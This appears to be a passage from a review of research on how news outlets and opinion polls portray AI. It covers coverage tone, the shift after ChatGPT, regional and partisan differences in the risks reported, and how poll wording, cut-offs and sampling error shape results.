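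Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. Most articles used neither extravagant nor disappointed language, but disappointed language was more common than extravagant language. More than half said AI had technical shortcomings, and more than half said it worked well, so some must have said both. Only five mentioned mass unemployment. Talk of catastrophe was rare too. However, the year ended with Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, and a Washington Post columnist worried that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

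Vicsek and colleagues define hype as grandiose language combined with rising coverage. Coverage had dipped since its 2019 peak, so they concluded that AI was not in a hype phase in these newspapers. They did not compare the claims with the evidence for them, so their count would have included glowing statements that were true and missed sober ones that overstated what a product could do.

Tone varied a great deal with the people an article quoted.

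| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a "stake" here include university researchers describing their own systems. Company sources may make coverage more positive, but the subject of an article may determine both its sources and its tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company, while one investigating police surveillance will call a lawyer. Some articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, including 38 per cent of those in the New York Times and 7 per cent of those in the Wall Street Journal.

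### What changed when ChatGPT arrived

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They avoided newspapers that charge for access and collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. A program then labelled each sentence about AI by the situation it described, such as somebody giving a warning or something being at risk.

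The share of articles with language about danger rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, while the total number of articles grew more than sixfold. The number of articles with such language therefore grew more than sevenfold, which is a better indication of what readers saw than the change in share.

| Articles about AI per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 132 | 842 |
| With language about danger | about 50 | about 377 |
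| Without it | about 82 | about 465 |

Most of the increase in articles with alarming language came from growth in AI coverage of every sort. These articles became more than seven times as common, which might well have led a regular reader to conclude that the mood had turned, but articles without such language also became more than five times as common. If the share with alarming language had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317 such articles every month. The totals for the later months may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages.

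After the release, the alarm was more often about AI itself. Two people each read 200 sentences about danger from before the release and 200 from after it. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the other earlier sentences, AI was fighting the danger or there was no clear threat. Fraud and cheating explained much of the rise, but vague threats from "AI" in general also roughly doubled.

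This can't all be attributed to ChatGPT, because the later period ended on 31 May 2023 and so included the letter calling for a pause and the first news of the extinction statement.

### Caution in North America

American news about AI sounds gloomier than AI news from some other places. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked whether the topic of AI was the reason. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They also collected 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or turned up in the search by accident. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each story in a sentence, reduce it to a few keywords and classify the article as positive, neutral or negative.

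North American morals were more often about risk, greed and scepticism, and less often about progress or cooperation. The models rated about 33 per cent of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere. But North American news was more negative in general, and the models rated about 41 per cent of its comparison articles as negative. American and Canadian journalists were therefore somewhat less negative about AI than about their other subjects.

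North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. This adjustment probably goes too far, because the same models had rated both the negativity and the moral from the same text. An article warning that a program misdiagnoses patients is negative because of the warning, so adjusting for negativity removes some of the caution being studied. The comparison with other news is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

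These articles still don't represent the views of the four regions, because most people in China, for example, don't read the news in English.

### Countries, parties and their chosen risks

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which dangers journalists wrote about in 31,252 freely available articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI, summarised each harm and sorted it into one of seven categories. The model did well on a sample of 300 that people had also sorted.

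Economic, social and environmental harms, such as inequality, appeared in 45 per cent of the South African articles, 37 per cent of the American ones and 25 per cent of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared most often in Australia, at 39 per cent, and least often in the United States, at 31 per cent. These percentages cover only articles that reported a harm, so they can't show which country's press was most worried overall, but they do show that journalists who agree that AI is dangerous may be thinking of different dangers.

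The political leaning of American outlets made as much difference to coverage as nationality did. Misuse appeared in 43 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36 per cent of those from left-wing ones. Discrimination and offensive content appeared in 36 per cent of right-wing outlets' articles and 25 per cent of left-wing outlets'. In this category, right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini drew the founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

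Left-wing and right-wing outlets also differed in how they covered AI systems that fail or behave unsafely. Allaham and colleagues quote left-wing outlets on how easily people could break ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", and right-wing outlets on machines that might annihilate humankind. These are examples rather than counts, and the right-wing group contained only about 460 articles. But if the pattern holds, a reader's politics may affect whether she hears that AI is too weak or too strong.

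### Where optimists and pessimists part

Counting articles shows what people emphasise but not why they disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find the step at which two opposing arguments diverge. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews mostly about science and technology, from April 2018 to March 2026.

They sorted the steps of an argument into five types. Someone who argues that AI will ruin the translation trade may say that chatbots already translate well (a current fact), that in five years they will outdo nearly all professionals (a forecast), and that agencies drop staff when software is cheaper (a cause). She may also assume that losing a skilled trade is bad (a value) and that checking a machine's draft is not really translating (a definition). Two language models extracted such steps, including unstated ones, from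 what each guest said, and a third combined their answers. The models then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for incompatible steps.

The table compares each type's share of the steps with its share of the disagreements, for extinction and for jobs. The two shares would be equal if disagreement were spread evenly across the steps. It counts only disagreements that did not follow from another one. Definitions make up the small remainder.

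| Type of step | Extinction: share of steps | Extinction: share of disagreements | Jobs: share of steps | Jobs: share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| Current fact | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Value | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

Guests talked about current facts more than anything else but disagreed about them much less than one would expect. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger is overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, but both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy answers that people survived earlier failures and could learn from them.

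Values and definitions seemed to matter more for the third topic, AI companions, than for the other two, though the sample was too small to be sure. One guest reported that chatbots reduce loneliness. Another did not dispute the measurements but doubted that an artificial friend gives lonely people what they are missing.

Denial of AI's capabilities explains little of the disagreement among these guests. Showing LeCun another benchmark result would not change his mind much, because he and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about what happens next. Louis Rosenberg's account of people who can't face the facts may fit others better, but a host who invites technologists to talk for hours is unlikely to interview many people who think chatbots are a fraud. Another limitation is that language models sorted the disputes. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which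 supports the accuracy of the summaries but doesn't test whether a given dispute was about a cause or a forecast.

### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters asking about AI give people a few seconds and a list of answers. Even so, the wording of a poll sometimes affects the results less than one would expect.

After the pause letter of 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The question's introduction mentioned the proposed pause and fears of profound risks, which might have influenced the answers. YouGov therefore asked again without the introduction, listing AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. The results were almost identical, with 18 per cent very concerned.

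Both versions were also ambiguous in another way, because "How concerned are you about the possibility?" can mean "How likely is it?" or "How bad would it be?" If two people put the chance at one in a thousand, one could sensibly answer "very concerned", since the whole species is at stake, and the other could answer "not very". Surveys that ask what people expect tend to produce lower figures. In a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, only 12 per cent of Americans expected a catastrophic outcome from highly capable AI.

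The choice of cut-off matters more. In a later YouGov survey, 41 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but only 14 per cent were very concerned. A newspaper could honestly report that two in five Americans fear such an end, or that one in seven do. Similarly, in AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effects on the environment, and 41 per cent were very or extremely concerned.

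Extinction ranks low among people's concerns when pollsters list several dangers. In the YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, twice the share who worried about the end of humanity. Extinction is even less prominent when people name the dangers themselves. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 Americans, asked those who thought AI unsafe to explain why in their own words. Their main reasons were that it gives wrong information, that bad people can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough. The last reason could include a fear of losing control of AI altogether, but it seems more like a complaint about missing laws.

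Many people say that extinction worries them when asked about it, but few seem to bring it up themselves. Their answers may still be true. Most people would say they don't want a house fire, though hardly anybody would mention one if asked what was on their mind.

The meaning of a poll answer also depends on whether the question sets a deadline. The YouGov question about the end of the human race doesn't, so a person who expects it in three centuries and a person who expects it by 2030 can both answer "very concerned". Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent applied to a single decade, and a poll question with no deadline can't show how many people agree with him.

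In another survey YouGov did set a date, asking how AI would compare with professionals ten years from now.

| Task | AI will be better | AI will be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 57% | 14% |
| Creating software | 44% | 19% |
| Conducting scientific research | 34% | 27% |
| Diagnosing illness | 32% | 32% |
| Creating visual art | 28% | 35% |
| Providing customer service | 25% | 42% |
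| Driving cars | 23% | 42% |

People who answer like this doubt forecasts about AI, which doesn't amount to denial. They don't dismiss AI as a trick, and they don't expect a superhuman machine either. The public can also overrate machines. In an American study of 264 visitors to a state fair, 88 per cent wrongly believed that surgical robots already operated by themselves.

Chance also limits what a poll can show. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults that October. For a simple random sample of that size, the usual margin of error on a result near 50 per cent is

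1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,770) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

YouGov reported a margin of error of 3.1 points, which probably reflects the precision lost by weighting the sample to resemble the whole population. The margin for a change between two such polls is about 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points. A three-point rise in fear of AI may therefore be due to sampling error alone.

### Experts and everyone else

Elon University's July 2025 *Poll* asked 1,005 American adults questions that the university had earlier asked several hundred experts. The public was considerably more negative than the experts about what AI would do to curiosity, creativity, decision-making and people's ability to think about their own thinking. Members of the public were also more likely to say they didn't know.

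Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the systems, or because people who dislike AI rarely choose to work on it. The university also chose whom to invite, so its experts may not be typical. The gap may not exist on every subject. In YouGov's survey about technology ending the human race, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, about the same as the 41 per cent of Americans overall. Most of the industry group probably had not worked on AI, but there is no sign that familiarity with the industry lessens this fear.

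### Worrying about AI and using it anyway

Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about. It also found that trust in AI remained low and that more people were concerned than excited. Civiqs had found the year before that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. If both figures described the same people at the same time, the overlap would have to be at least

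51 + 67 − 100 = 18 per cent

and it could be as high as 51. Since the polls were about seven months apart and asked different samples, this is only a rough guide, but a sizeable group of Americans must be using something they don't trust to be safe.

People can use AI while believing it harms society, just as they drive while believing that traffic kills too many pedestrians. A chatbot usually benefits its user immediately, whereas the harms people name fall largely on others or on society. A student may use a chatbot for her essays because her classmates do, and still believe that everyone would learn more if nobody had one. We therefore can't infer from her use that she approves, or from her disapproval that she thinks it doesn't work. People also often use AI for small tasks. When YouGov surveyed Americans in June 2025 for an article about their growing pessimism over AI's effect on society,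 31 per cent said they had used AI to amuse themselves and 29 per cent to translate something.

One person can hold several of these feelings at once. In March 2025 YouGov let people choose as many words as they liked for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 44 per cent "skeptical". These add up to 145 per cent. Let x be the share of people who chose at least two of the three words. Nobody could choose more than three, and everyone else chose one at most, so

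3x + (1 − x) ≥ 1.45

which makes x at least 22.5 per cent. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, including the United States, and found that the four feelings in their title distinguished one country's response from another's. They were describing a mixture whose proportions varied, well before ChatGPT.

Civiqs found that the small group of people who used AI most often, including daily users, had very positive opinions of it. Frequent use may make people like AI, or they may use it often because they already like it.

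### Does coverage shape opinion?

Fast and Horvitz used the New York Times as a stand-in for public opinion, as researchers often do when they have no old polls, but newspapers are unreliable for this purpose. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 53 per cent of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. A year or two later, Vicsek and colleagues found that only five of 208 articles mentioned mass unemployment. The samples cover different countries and dates, but people evidently worried about job losses even without frequent coverage.

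Some evidence suggests that news coverage and public opinion are connected. In Piper and Pearman's study, Indian coverage of AI was much less negative than North American coverage. India also had the highest support for AI, at 84.5 per cent, in an international comparison cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025). Among the 251 studies of public attitudes in that review, some linked following science news with more favourable views of AI, and others linked negative or exaggerated portrayals with more fear of losing control.

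Positive news coverage may have made Indians optimistic about AI, or Indian editors may be writing for readers who already expect technology to improve their lives. Trust in national institutions, which correlates with support for AI across countries, could encourage both the coverage and the optimism. In the United States, general pessimism could encourage both negative coverage and negative opinion. Yahoo/YouGov found that 59 per cent of Americans thought the country was on the wrong track, and people who feel that way may expect the worst of AI even if they have read nothing about it. Readers also choose their newspapers, so anxious people may pick ones with more negative coverage.

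Timing doesn't show whether news coverage made people worry about AI, either. Suppose worry had doubled in the spring of 2023, just after alarming coverage multiplied. The coverage might have caused the increase, but millions of people had also just tried ChatGPT, and some of them would have been unnerved by it even without the coverage.

Experiments can separate these explanations, because the researcher decides who reads what. Nearly 60 per cent of the studies Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and only about 12 per cent were survey experiments. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised ratings of that risk, and Khadpe and colleagues changed people's opinion of a chatbot by describing it differently. But in one experiment on medical diagnosis in the review, telling people that AI was more accurate than doctors did not make them trust it more, while giving them a choice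 between the two and nudging them towards the AI did.

All of these experiments were short. To measure the effects of months of news coverage, researchers would need a change in people's reading that was unrelated to AI, such as a strike that closed a local newspaper or a news website that suddenly began to charge. They could then compare readers who lost their usual news with similar readers who kept it.
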